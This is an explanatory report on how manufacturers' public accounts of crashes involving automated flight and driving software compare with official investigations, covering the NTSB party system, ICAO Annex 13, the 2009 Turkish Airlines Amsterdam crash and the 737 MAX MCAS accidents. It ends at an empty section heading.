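# How manufacturers' public accounts of automated safety systems compare with accident investigations

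## Who investigates a crash, and what a manufacturer may say meanwhile

When an aircraft or a car crashes while software is flying or driving it, the manufacturer usually gives a public account of the crash within days, in a press release, a blog post or an interview. A second explanation usually comes from a safety investigation, which often takes more than a year. This is an official inquiry meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or damages.

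A manufacturer's public account of a crash can differ a lot from what investigators later find. In March 2018 a Tesla running on Autopilot, software that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Less than three weeks later Tesla stated that the crash could only have happened because the driver was not paying attention. Nearly two years after that, the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), agreed that the driver was inattentive but also found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards the barrier. In other cases investigators have confirmed what the company said.

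### Who decides what

Several authorities may look into the same crash, and they answer different questions.

| Who | What they decide | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigators: the NTSB, France's BEA, Indonesia's KNKT | Why the crash happened and how to prevent another | No legal burden of proof; the evidence has to support the finding |
| Regulators: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for aircraft, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for US cars | Whether a design may enter service, or needs a fix or a recall | For aircraft, that the design meets the rules or has an unsafe condition; for cars, a defect that poses an unreasonable risk |
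| Prosecutors, before a criminal court | Whether a company or person committed a particular crime | In the US, guilt beyond reasonable doubt; in France, enough to give the judges an "inner conviction" of guilt |
| Civil courts | Whether someone owes damages | In the US, usually that the claim is more likely true than not |

A company can therefore come out badly from a safety investigation and still win in court, without either body having made a mistake.

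The NTSB's board members are political appointees, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Staff write a draft, and the members vote on the probable cause, the formal statement of why the accident happened (NTSB, 2024). The board has five seats, but they are not always full. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the board would drop to three members unless someone new took a seat before 2 October.

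Investigators can only recommend changes, and regulators decide whether to make them. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in 2025, the NTSB sent the FAA 33 recommendations and judged 11 of the replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA and EASA must approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, which is called type certification, but US carmakers certify their own cars and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards.

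### An air accident inquiry, step by step

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the procedure for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Some of the Annex's provisions are standards, which countries must follow unless they notify ICAO of a difference, and others are only recommendations. The Annex makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires countries to keep it separate from any proceedings about blame. It also defines "causes" so that naming one does not imply fault.

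The country where a crash happens leads the investigation, though it can delegate all or part of the work. If a crash happens on the high seas, the country that registered the aircraft leads instead, so France's BEA investigated the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic.

The countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative to the inquiry. The manufacturer takes part only through advisers, whom it proposes and its government appoints. When an American-built aircraft crashes abroad, the maker's engineers therefore work under the NTSB's supervision in an inquiry led by another country. Representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and join the deliberations about causes. In return, they and their advisers must hand over all the relevant information they have, and must not disclose the inquiry's progress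 or findings without the lead country's consent. A country whose citizens died has far fewer rights. Its expert may visit the scene, see facts that the lead country has cleared for release, and receive the final report.

The country leading the investigation must have specialists read out the flight recorders without delay, in another country's laboratory if it lacks an adequate one. Participants in the investigation may attend the readout, so a manufacturer's engineers can learn what the recorders contain well before the public does.

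The lead country sends out a preliminary report within thirty days, giving the early facts without a finding of cause. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lets the lead country choose whether to make this report public or keep it confidential. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, however, the current edition of the Annex, in force since November 2024, recommends publishing the report within the thirty days and releasing facts even earlier, partly to keep the information in circulation as accurate as possible. Because this is a recommendation and not a standard, a manufacturer may still be the only party commenting publicly.

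The lead country then sends a draft of the final report to the countries involved, and should let the manufacturer and the airline see it through their governments. Comments are normally due within thirty days, or sixty on request. Before the 2024 edition the period was sixty days, according to an ICAO training document. The lead country must either work the substance of a comment into the text or, if the commenting country prefers, append the comment to the report. The appendices are worth reading because they may include an unresolved technical disagreement in full.

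The final report should be public within twelve months "if possible". Otherwise, the lead country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. Many inquiries run late or never finish. IFALPA (2026), the international pilots' federation, cites an airline-industry review in which only 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023 had completed reports. The Annex also requires the country to reopen the case if significant new evidence turns up after the final report.

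No comparable treaty covers road crashes. The NTSB works with state or local authorities on the highway crashes it chooses to investigate, and most crashes never get an inquiry this thorough.

### The party system

The NTSB brings the manufacturer into its own investigations more directly, as a "party". It does so largely because it has too few staff to keep a specialist for every flight computer and driver-assistance system. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle some 2,000 aviation cases and 500 other transport cases a year. The manufacturer also holds the design documents and source code, and often the log data on pedal, steering, speed and software states that a modern car stores or sends to the manufacturer. Another argument for including the company is safety, since it learns early what it has to fix.

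Only the FAA has a right to take part in an NTSB investigation, and only in aviation cases. Other parties must be invited, and a company that accepts gives up much of its freedom to speak publicly. Its representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, in which they promise to follow the investigators' directions, to withhold nothing relevant, and to take part to improve safety, not to prepare for litigation. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not serve. The accompanying guidance tells parties not to share their opinions about the accident outside the investigation until the board adopts its final report, and the NTSB insists that it alone inform the public about the investigation's progress.

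The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) restricts more than press interviews. A party needs the lead investigator's approval even to send its own customers an update that contains information about the investigation. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must share the findings. It may still submit proposed findings and a proposed probable cause in writing. But the NTSB's staff analyse the evidence without the parties, so the American system is stricter on this point than Annex 13.

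If a company discusses an investigation publicly anyway, the NTSB can suspend or revoke its party status, as it did with Tesla during the Mountain View investigation. In June 2024, the NTSB imposed a milder penalty on Boeing in a case unrelated to software. A panel covering an unused door had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight that January. A Boeing executive later discussed the investigation at a media briefing and, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), was "speculating about possible causes". In its letter to Boeing, the NTSB added that some of the information was either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. This is arguably the more serious complaint, because a party may not withhold information from the investigation.

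Boeing kept its party status but lost access to investigative information and the right to question other parties at the upcoming hearing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement*. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024), the NTSB warned that Boeing could lose its party status after another breach.

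When the NTSB expels a manufacturer from an investigation, it loses the help of engineers it needed. The agency can still subpoena documents and witnesses, but without those engineers it may not know which documents to request. Expulsion also frees the company to speak publicly, because the promise of silence binds only parties to the investigation.

### Should investigators depend on the maker?

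Critics have attacked this dependence for decades, most of all after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996. One question was whether heat from the air-conditioning units had produced flammable vapour in the centre fuel tank. According to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on the point, although it did. It took three years, the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom of information request to get the study released. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions. A former NTSB investigator told Salon that he had met delays, shadings or misleading statements from parties "all the time".

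The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned an outside study from RAND, a research institute. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party process works well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that may jeopardise the integrity of an investigation or appear to do so. It recommended strengthening the process, not abolishing it. The researchers were at least as worried about the NTSB's shortages of training, equipment and facilities. Shortly before publication, Lebow told Salon that the NTSB should draw more on NASA, the Air Force and universities. The Congressional Research Service (2006) still described a "heavy reliance" on experts with a stake in the outcome, and noted that some experts wanted closer ties with government laboratories and universities instead.

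Defenders reply that the conflicts of interest offset one another. The airline would rather blame the aircraft, the manufacturer would rather blame the pilots, the pilots' union disagrees with both, and each checks the others' work. Hall also cited the 737's rudder. Boeing's own tests found a flaw that could jam it, and the company reported the flaw to investigators and paid well over $100 million for the redesign.

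The rudder is a good example, since outsiders probably would not have found the fault as quickly. The balancing argument applies less well to car crashes. A crash may involve one manufacturer and one dead driver, with no airline or union taking part in the investigation to contest the maker's reading of its own data. The driver's family cannot do so as a party either, because the NTSB does not admit claimants or their representatives. Lebow defended that exclusion, arguing that families lack technical expertise and that lawyers would rush to sign up clients. The plaintiffs' lawyer Terry O'Reilly thought the NTSB should instead admit experts hired by the families.

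### What a jury may hear

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), "no part of a report of the Board" about an accident may be used as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from it, so plaintiffs in such a case cannot use an NTSB finding against a manufacturer, even though it would be powerful evidence.

*Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) explains that the rule barring crash reports from court began as a compromise. In the late 1920s the Commerce Department kept its crash investigations secret, partly because it feared that lawsuits would ruin the young airlines and aircraft makers. A 1931 crash that killed the famous football coach Knute Rockne made the secrecy untenable. In 1934 Congress ordered the department to publish the probable cause of every fatal accident and, in exchange, barred the reports from court.

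Federal appeals courts decided in the 1960s that the law's purpose required them to exclude only the agency's views on probable cause, although "no part", read literally, would exclude even the length of a skid mark. The NTSB's regulations now distinguish between a "Board accident report", which contains the board's conclusions, and a "factual accident report", which contains the results of the investigator's work. The agency does not object to the use of factual reports in litigation. In a major investigation, these include the reports of the specialist group leaders, according to the regulation quoted by Alan Armstrong Law. A jury can therefore see recorder data and test results, but has to decide the cause for itself.

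The line between facts and probable cause has become harder to draw since around 2017, when the NTSB began merging the two into a single "final report" in many aviation cases. In 2018 a federal judge in Louisiana struck one of these reports, quotations included, from the record. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a similar ruling in Washington state, where the judge also struck the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on the report.

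People suing over an air crash cannot get the wreckage or the recorder data until the NTSB has finished, as the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* points out. The manufacturer's engineers, though, may have been working with the same material since the first week.

### Terms for the courtroom and the car

US product liability suits over automated systems mostly rest on two claims, design defect and failure to warn. A design defect is a fault in the design that makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when it is built as intended. Depending on the state, the jury decides whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits given a reasonable alternative design. Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger the manufacturer knew or should have known about. Showing that the software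 worked as designed does not by itself defeat either claim.

Juries can also split the blame, which lawyers call comparative or shared fault. Suppose a jury sets the loss at $10 million and puts 70% of the fault on the driver and 30% on the carmaker. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the carmaker owes $3 million in compensation. Any punitive damages the law allows are added to that amount.

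Fault in a car crash depends largely on who was supposed to be driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 driver assistance, meaning the software steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, at Level 4 the system has to reach a safe stop by itself, and Level 5 would work wherever a human can drive. Companies often test automated driving systems with an employee behind the wheel who is meant to intervene, so a human can also be at fault in a crash during testing.

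### How an account and a finding can differ

"The company was wrong" covers several different situations, and a single statement can fit more than one of them.

- The account contains a wrong fact. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise told reporters that its car had stopped immediately after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco, when it had gone on to drag her about 20 feet.
- It leaves out a fact that matters. After the Lion Air crash of 2018, Boeing's statement of 6 November discussed false readings from a sensor and did not mention MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down because of them.
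- It takes a different view of cause. Tesla and the NTSB both had an inattentive driver in Mountain View, but only the NTSB made Autopilot's steering part of the cause.
- It offers a statistic that does not support the claim. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, Tesla wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 94 million miles for all US vehicles. A single death is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, and the two figures cover different cars on different roads.

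## Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, 2009: a faulty altimeter and a disputed report

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. A false altimeter reading had caused the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, to cut the engines to idle at 2,000 feet. The crew noticed too late how slow the aircraft had become.

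The dispute over this crash is mostly about what Boeing and American officials told the Dutch Safety Board, which led the investigation, and how much of that appeared in the Board's final report. Boeing's statements to the press matter less to it.

### The last two minutes

A 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot engaged. The right altimeter worked properly, but the left one gave a height of −8 feet. The investigators never established why, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Thales, which made the altimeter's computer, suspected that the signal had passed straight from one antenna to the other.

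The autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was in use, and would switch to the right one only if the left reported a fault. The left altimeter had marked its reading of −8 feet as usable, so the autothrottle kept using it. Below 27 feet, with the flaps extended, the autothrottle enters a landing mode that reduces the engines to idle for touchdown. It does not do this while the aircraft is holding an altitude, so the false reading had no effect on thrust until the crew began their descent from 2,000 feet.

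| Time | Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | The aircraft lines up with the runway, slightly above the normal descent path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | The crew start a steeper descent; the autothrottle cuts thrust to idle and "RETARD" appears on both pilots' displays |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | The aircraft reaches the descent path |
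| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | The crew set the flaps for landing |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed starts to fall below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | about 107 knots | The control columns shake, warning of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | | The thrust levers go fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | | The flight data recorder stops |

Idle thrust looked normal at first because the crew had to lose height and speed together. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so close in that it had to meet the descent path from above. The thrust should have increased once the aircraft slowed to 144 knots. For the next 24 seconds the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the path, and the speed kept falling, while the pilots worked through a landing checklist they should already have finished. Under the airline's rules, the captain should have abandoned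 the landing at 1,000 feet.

When the stall warning activated, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took control, the first officer probably let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and Boeing's flight tests showed that recovery from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have prevented the crash.

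### What Boeing knew and what it told airlines

Boeing had known about this fault for years. In January 2004 it added a warning to the Dispatch Deviation Guide, a manual that crews consult before departure if something on the aircraft is broken. If a radio altimeter was not working, crews were not to use the autopilot or autothrottle associated with it for approach and landing. In June 2004 Boeing's Safety Review Board discussed two flights on which false readings had triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board concluded that this was not a safety problem, reasoning that it was very unlikely to happen below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to step in.

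Some evidence supported that view. The landing mode had come on too early on two of the accident aircraft's flights in the days before the crash, and neither crew thought it worth reporting. Pilots generally reported few of these faults. The aircraft's data showed 148 false altimeter readings in 1,143 flights, and most of those readings were never entered in the maintenance log. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that more reports might have led Boeing to look at the problem again.

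But the statistics were weaker than they looked, because the usual method divides failures by total flying hours, and a false reading can trigger the landing mode only during the approach, a small part of any flight. That method put the risk well below the level that required action. The Board suggested that in such cases it could be useful to calculate the risk from time spent in the approach.

On 2 March 2009, five days after the crash, Boeing's Safety Review Board decided that there was a safety issue after all. Two days later the Dutch Safety Board (2009) announced a warning to Boeing, and Boeing sent airlines the facts known by then. In a technical bulletin on 19 March, Boeing explained that a false height could trigger the landing mode and told crews that they "must carefully monitor primary flight instruments".

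The Board had also asked Boeing whether the 2004 restriction should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing thought it should not, arguing that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one set off no alert. Boeing also argued that no single checklist could cover every version of the fault, and that switching off systems that still had a working backup would remove useful functions. The Board conceded that a checklist might not be suitable, but maintained that Boeing should have told pilots about the problem in 2004, for instance in an operations bulletin. Boeing could not explain why it had not done so.

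### Dekker's study

The Board hired Sidney Dekker, a professor in Sweden who had also flown the 737 part-time, to investigate the crew's side of the accident. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) analysed the crash as an "automation surprise", in which an automatic system does something its operators did not expect and could not easily have predicted. The Board received the study in July 2009 and did not publish it.

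It became widely known in January 2020, when Chris Hamby of the New York Times described it in an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. By then two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed after a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the 2009 accident looked like a missed warning.

Dekker acknowledged that the pilots had made fatal mistakes, but put much of the responsibility on Boeing. He criticized the company for letting the autothrottle rely on one altimeter when the aircraft carried two, which left "a single-failure pathway in place". He also criticized its documentation. The crew had noticed that the left altimeter was wrong, but from Boeing's manuals they could reasonably have concluded that this didn't matter, since the right-hand systems were flying the aircraft. The pilots' manual never explained that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. A 737 instructor who had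 studied under Dekker told Hamby that almost no 737 pilots knew this.

Dekker also sharply criticized Boeing's advice after the crash. In the study's summary, which a pilot quoted in the forum thread *NYT: How Boeing's Responsibility in a Deadly Crash ‘Got Buried’*, he wrote that Boeing was in effect telling crews "to mistrust their machine and to stare harder at it". Decades of research had shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and the advice did not address the single altimeter.

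Boeing had a partial technical fix. From 2006 it installed software on new aircraft that compared the two altimeters' readings and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. It also offered the update for some existing aircraft, but about 1,200 older ones, including the one that crashed, had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use it. After the crash Boeing developed a compatible version, and the FAA made it mandatory. In the Dutch tests, however, the comparison software did not always prevent the landing mode from coming on by mistake.

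### The comments on the draft

As Annex 13 provides, the Dutch Safety Board sent its draft report for comment to 16 parties, including Boeing, the FAA, the NTSB, Turkish Airlines and the spouses of the dead pilots. All of them replied, and their comments and the Board's answers fill almost 80 pages of the final report.

The Board changed its report in response to many of these objections. It reworded several passages after Thales insisted that its computer had not malfunctioned, since −8 feet is within the altimeter's valid range. Turkish Airlines objected to a sentence about the crew "relying heavily on the automatic system", and Britain's accident investigators questioned the evidence for it. The Board deleted the sentence.

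The American comments were the most extensive. An NTSB official, Joe Sedor, led the American team, and the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing submitted their remarks jointly. Hamby traced what became of several of them:

| What the draft contained | American comment | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| It was "remarkable" that some older aircraft had no software fix available | The change was unnecessary, as "no unacceptable risk had been identified" | The Board removed the statement |
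| An account of how Boeing handles potential safety problems | Incorrect, incomplete and too simple | The Board inserted an American description and added that Boeing's criteria were stricter than the FAA's |
| Studies, some by "Boeing itself", found that complex automation often confuses pilots | This misrepresented and oversimplified the research | The Board dropped the mention of Boeing |
| Boeing had not given pilots information that might have helped | Boeing had given "appropriate guidance", and the aircraft was "easily recoverable" | The Board kept the criticism but softened some wording |

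At the Americans' request, the Board also put more emphasis on the crew's errors. It added that the captain could have used an aborted landing as a lesson for the first officer. Some of the new sentences followed the American wording almost exactly, without attribution.

Not every change was a concession to Boeing's interests. The British investigators, who had no aircraft to defend, queried what appears to be the same "remarkable" passage, arguing that software which works as intended needs no update. The American defence of the missing update is harder to accept because it relied on an assessment that Boeing made before the crash and had since reversed.

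"Easily recoverable" also understates the difficulty. The simulator tests support the claim that the crew could have recovered. But Turkish Airlines pointed out in its comments that Boeing's stall procedure did not include disconnecting an autothrottle that might pull the thrust levers back, and the Board called the procedure's guidance unclear and insufficient.

### Did the Board soften its criticism of Boeing?

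NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults in 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* (2020) summarised the charge that American comments had led the Board to leave out most of Dekker's study. Dekker and another person familiar with the matter told Hamby that the Board had planned to publish the study but then decided not to. Dekker estimated that the final report included only about a page's worth of it.

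The Board's spokeswoman, Sara Vernooij, replied that it was not common to publish expert studies, that the Board alone had decided about this one, and that it had used the parts it considered relevant. She added that amending a draft after comments was common practice, but she would not discuss particular changes. The Board released the study the day after Hamby's article appeared, as the New York Times reported in *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*.

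Boeing called it "typical and critical to successful investigations" for manufacturers to work with the authorities. Sedor said investigators often revise reports after feedback, and that it was not unusual for American officials to comment jointly with Boeing. He agreed that reliance on a single sensor had contributed to both this accident and the MAX crashes, but warned against reducing complex events to that one factor. The FAA made a similar argument.

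The published documents support part of the charge, since they show that the Americans asked for specific changes and that the Board made many of them. The only evidence that American pressure kept Dekker's study out of print is the sequence of events and the recollection of two people, one of them Dekker, and the Board denies the allegation. Several of the experts who told Hamby that the study had been underused had ties to Dekker, including his doctoral adviser and a former student. However, a senior FAA official, speaking anonymously, also praised the study.

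The final report is also harder on Boeing than the charge suggests. The Dutch Safety Board called the autothrottle design unsafe and wrote that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004. It said that none of Boeing's manuals or training documents for 737 pilots mentioned the dependence on the left altimeter, and that the crew could not have been expected to work out the danger from what they knew. It also agreed with Dekker that the cockpit recording did not prove a breakdown in the crew's cooperation. These passages seem to draw on the study, and if so, Dekker's estimate of one page looks low. Some of the sharpest criticism is in the opening chapter, which Boeing could not comment on because the Board had left it out of the draft it circulated.

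The report gives little emphasis to human factors or Boeing's role. The Board broke up the draft's separate section on human factors and scattered it through the analysis. The main conclusion covers the altimeter, the autothrottle's response, the controllers' instructions and the crew's errors, but leaves out Boeing's decision in 2004 and the gap in its manuals. At the press conference the Board's chairman said, "The pilots could have prevented this." Someone who knew only the main conclusion and this remark would have come away with a view close to the American position.

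The Board published the comments, so readers can trace some of this influence. But its only answer is often "Text has been amended", and without the draft, readers cannot tell how much changed. The Americans also commented jointly, which makes it hard to separate the NTSB's judgement from Boeing's. A manufacturer's account can therefore enter an official report through the comment process, sometimes in the manufacturer's own words. Where the two agree, the report is not a fully independent check on the manufacturer's account.

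## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s only a few months old. On each, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

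Before the Amsterdam crash of 2009, Boeing had reasoned that pilots had enough warnings to cope with a failed altimeter. It relied on similar reasoning for the MAX, and this time defended it in public. Investigators, regulators and Congress examined that defence and confirmed serious failings at Lion Air, but they also found that Boeing had been wrong to count on pilots to recognise the malfunction on the MAX and respond at once.

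### How MCAS worked

The MAX is an updated 737-800 with larger engines. During its design, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

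According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack was above a certain value. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and each fed its own flight control computer. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, so MCAS used one sensor's readings without comparing them with the other's.

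Boeing also had to change how the control column worked. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser motor from pushing the nose down. MCAS had to be able to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

The first version of MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to lower speeds, and the limit rose to about 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after this change and kept the original hazard rating.

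Airline pilots did not know about MCAS. KNKT found that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about it, as quoted in The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that Boeing planned to play MCAS down. Employees worried that if they presented it as a new function, regulators might require more certification work and more pilot training.

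The Lion Air crew apparently stopped MCAS temporarily without knowing it. After the first two activations, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the nose-down commands stopped. The commands resumed after the crew retracted the flaps.

### One false reading, several activations

The stabiliser can move through 17.1 degrees, which the cockpit indicator shows in units from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. In normal flight, the stabiliser sits much nearer the nose-down end. When MCAS first activated on Flight 302, the indicator read 4.6, so the stabiliser was only 4.6 units from its nose-down limit.

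MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A full activation of 2.5 degrees therefore took about nine seconds. The first activation on Flight 302 lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, according to the French BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. A second full activation needed 2.5 units, but only 2.1 were left.

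Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which drive the same motor. But using the switches also reset the software, so if the false reading persisted five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would always trim back to neutral, so each activation would start from the same place.

That takes longer than it sounds. On Flight 302 the captain needed nine seconds of trimming to cancel an activation that had run for about seven, which puts the speed of the pilot's switch at about 0.21 units a second. At that rate, undoing a full activation takes about 12 seconds. Pilots usually hold the switch for two or three. Suppose that a crew starts at 4.6 units and trims for three seconds after each activation:

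| Elapsed time | What happens | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS starts | 4.6 units |
| 9 s | First activation ends | 2.1 |
| 12 s | Pilot stops trimming | 2.7 |
| 17 s | MCAS starts again | 2.7 |
| 26 s | Second activation ends | 0.2 |
| 29 s | Pilot stops trimming | 0.8 |
| 34 s | MCAS starts again | 0.8 |
| 37 s | Stabiliser reaches its limit | 0 |

A crew that used trim to counter each MCAS activation fully could keep control for much longer. The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 activations in about six minutes, and lost control after they failed to cancel the last few completely. The only lasting remedy in the procedures was to cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches beside the thrust levers.

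### What Boeing said

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser move nose-down repeatedly. It told pilots to use an existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which includes switching off the stabiliser motor, and to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The FAA made these instructions mandatory the next day. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, which Boeing named in a message to airlines on 10 November.

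Indonesia published its preliminary report in late November, and Boeing responded with a statement, which World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* reprinted in full. Boeing said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" and listed the repairs that Lion Air's engineers had attempted in the days before the crash. It noted that a different crew had met the same problem in the same aircraft the previous evening, switched off the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta, and that the preliminary report did not state whether the pilots of Flight 610 had done the same. Boeing said the runaway stabiliser procedure was the right response to unintended movement "regardless of source", but it again did not name the automated system that had caused the movement.

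In December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on MCAS in which it defended how it had developed and certified the system.

When Ethiopia's preliminary report on the second crash came out in April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that false sensor data had activated MCAS on both flights, and said of the risk, "We own it." But later that month he told investors that nothing had slipped through the certification process, and told reporters after Boeing's annual meeting that in some cases the crews had not completely followed the procedures.

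Boeing's tone had changed by October, when it responded to Indonesia's final report. Its statement named MCAS, praised the investigators and did not mention mistakes by the pilots or the airline (Boeing, 2019). It listed three changes to the software: MCAS would now compare both sensors, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. Boeing called the first change "a new layer of protection", which was generous because the aircraft already had both sensors. Each change removed a feature that had contributed to the crashes, but Boeing did not call the original design a mistake.

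### Was the existing procedure enough?

Boeing's central claim was true in a narrow sense. The procedure existed, cut power to the motor that MCAS used, and had worked on the evening before the Lion Air crash. It was less clear that ordinary pilots would recognise that they needed it when several alarms were going off and they knew nothing about MCAS.

The NTSB took part in both foreign investigations and published its recommendations in September 2019. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under the FAA's guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic result, but this restriction does not apply to "major" hazards, so the rating allowed Boeing to let MCAS depend on one sensor.

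The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, immediately trim to relieve the force on the column, and treat continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser. To check these assumptions, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator while the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of that failure, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Dana Schulze of the NTSB told reporters that Boeing had not evaluated the "actual scenario" of the two crashes, according to Shepardson (2019).

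The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond with what crews did on three flights, the two that crashed and a Lion Air flight the evening before that airline's crash. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the assumptions behind the certification did not match what these pilots had faced, which was several alarms at once.

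Boeing also had some evidence that slow reactions were dangerous. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, before Boeing extended the system to lower speeds, and the result was "catastrophic".

The crew that kept control had advantages that weaken its value as evidence for Boeing. A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain also knew that engineers had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Even so, more than two minutes passed between the captain's first urgency call and the crew cutting power to the motor. When the captain later switched the motor back on, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so the captain switched it off for good.

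Boeing, summarising the preliminary report, described the rest of that flight as uneventful, but KNKT wrote in its final report that the stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain made a second urgency call, had trouble communicating over the noise, and reported a "sense of panic and mental pressure". The crew saved the aircraft, but the flight hardly showed that the failure was easy to manage.

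### "As safe as any airplane"

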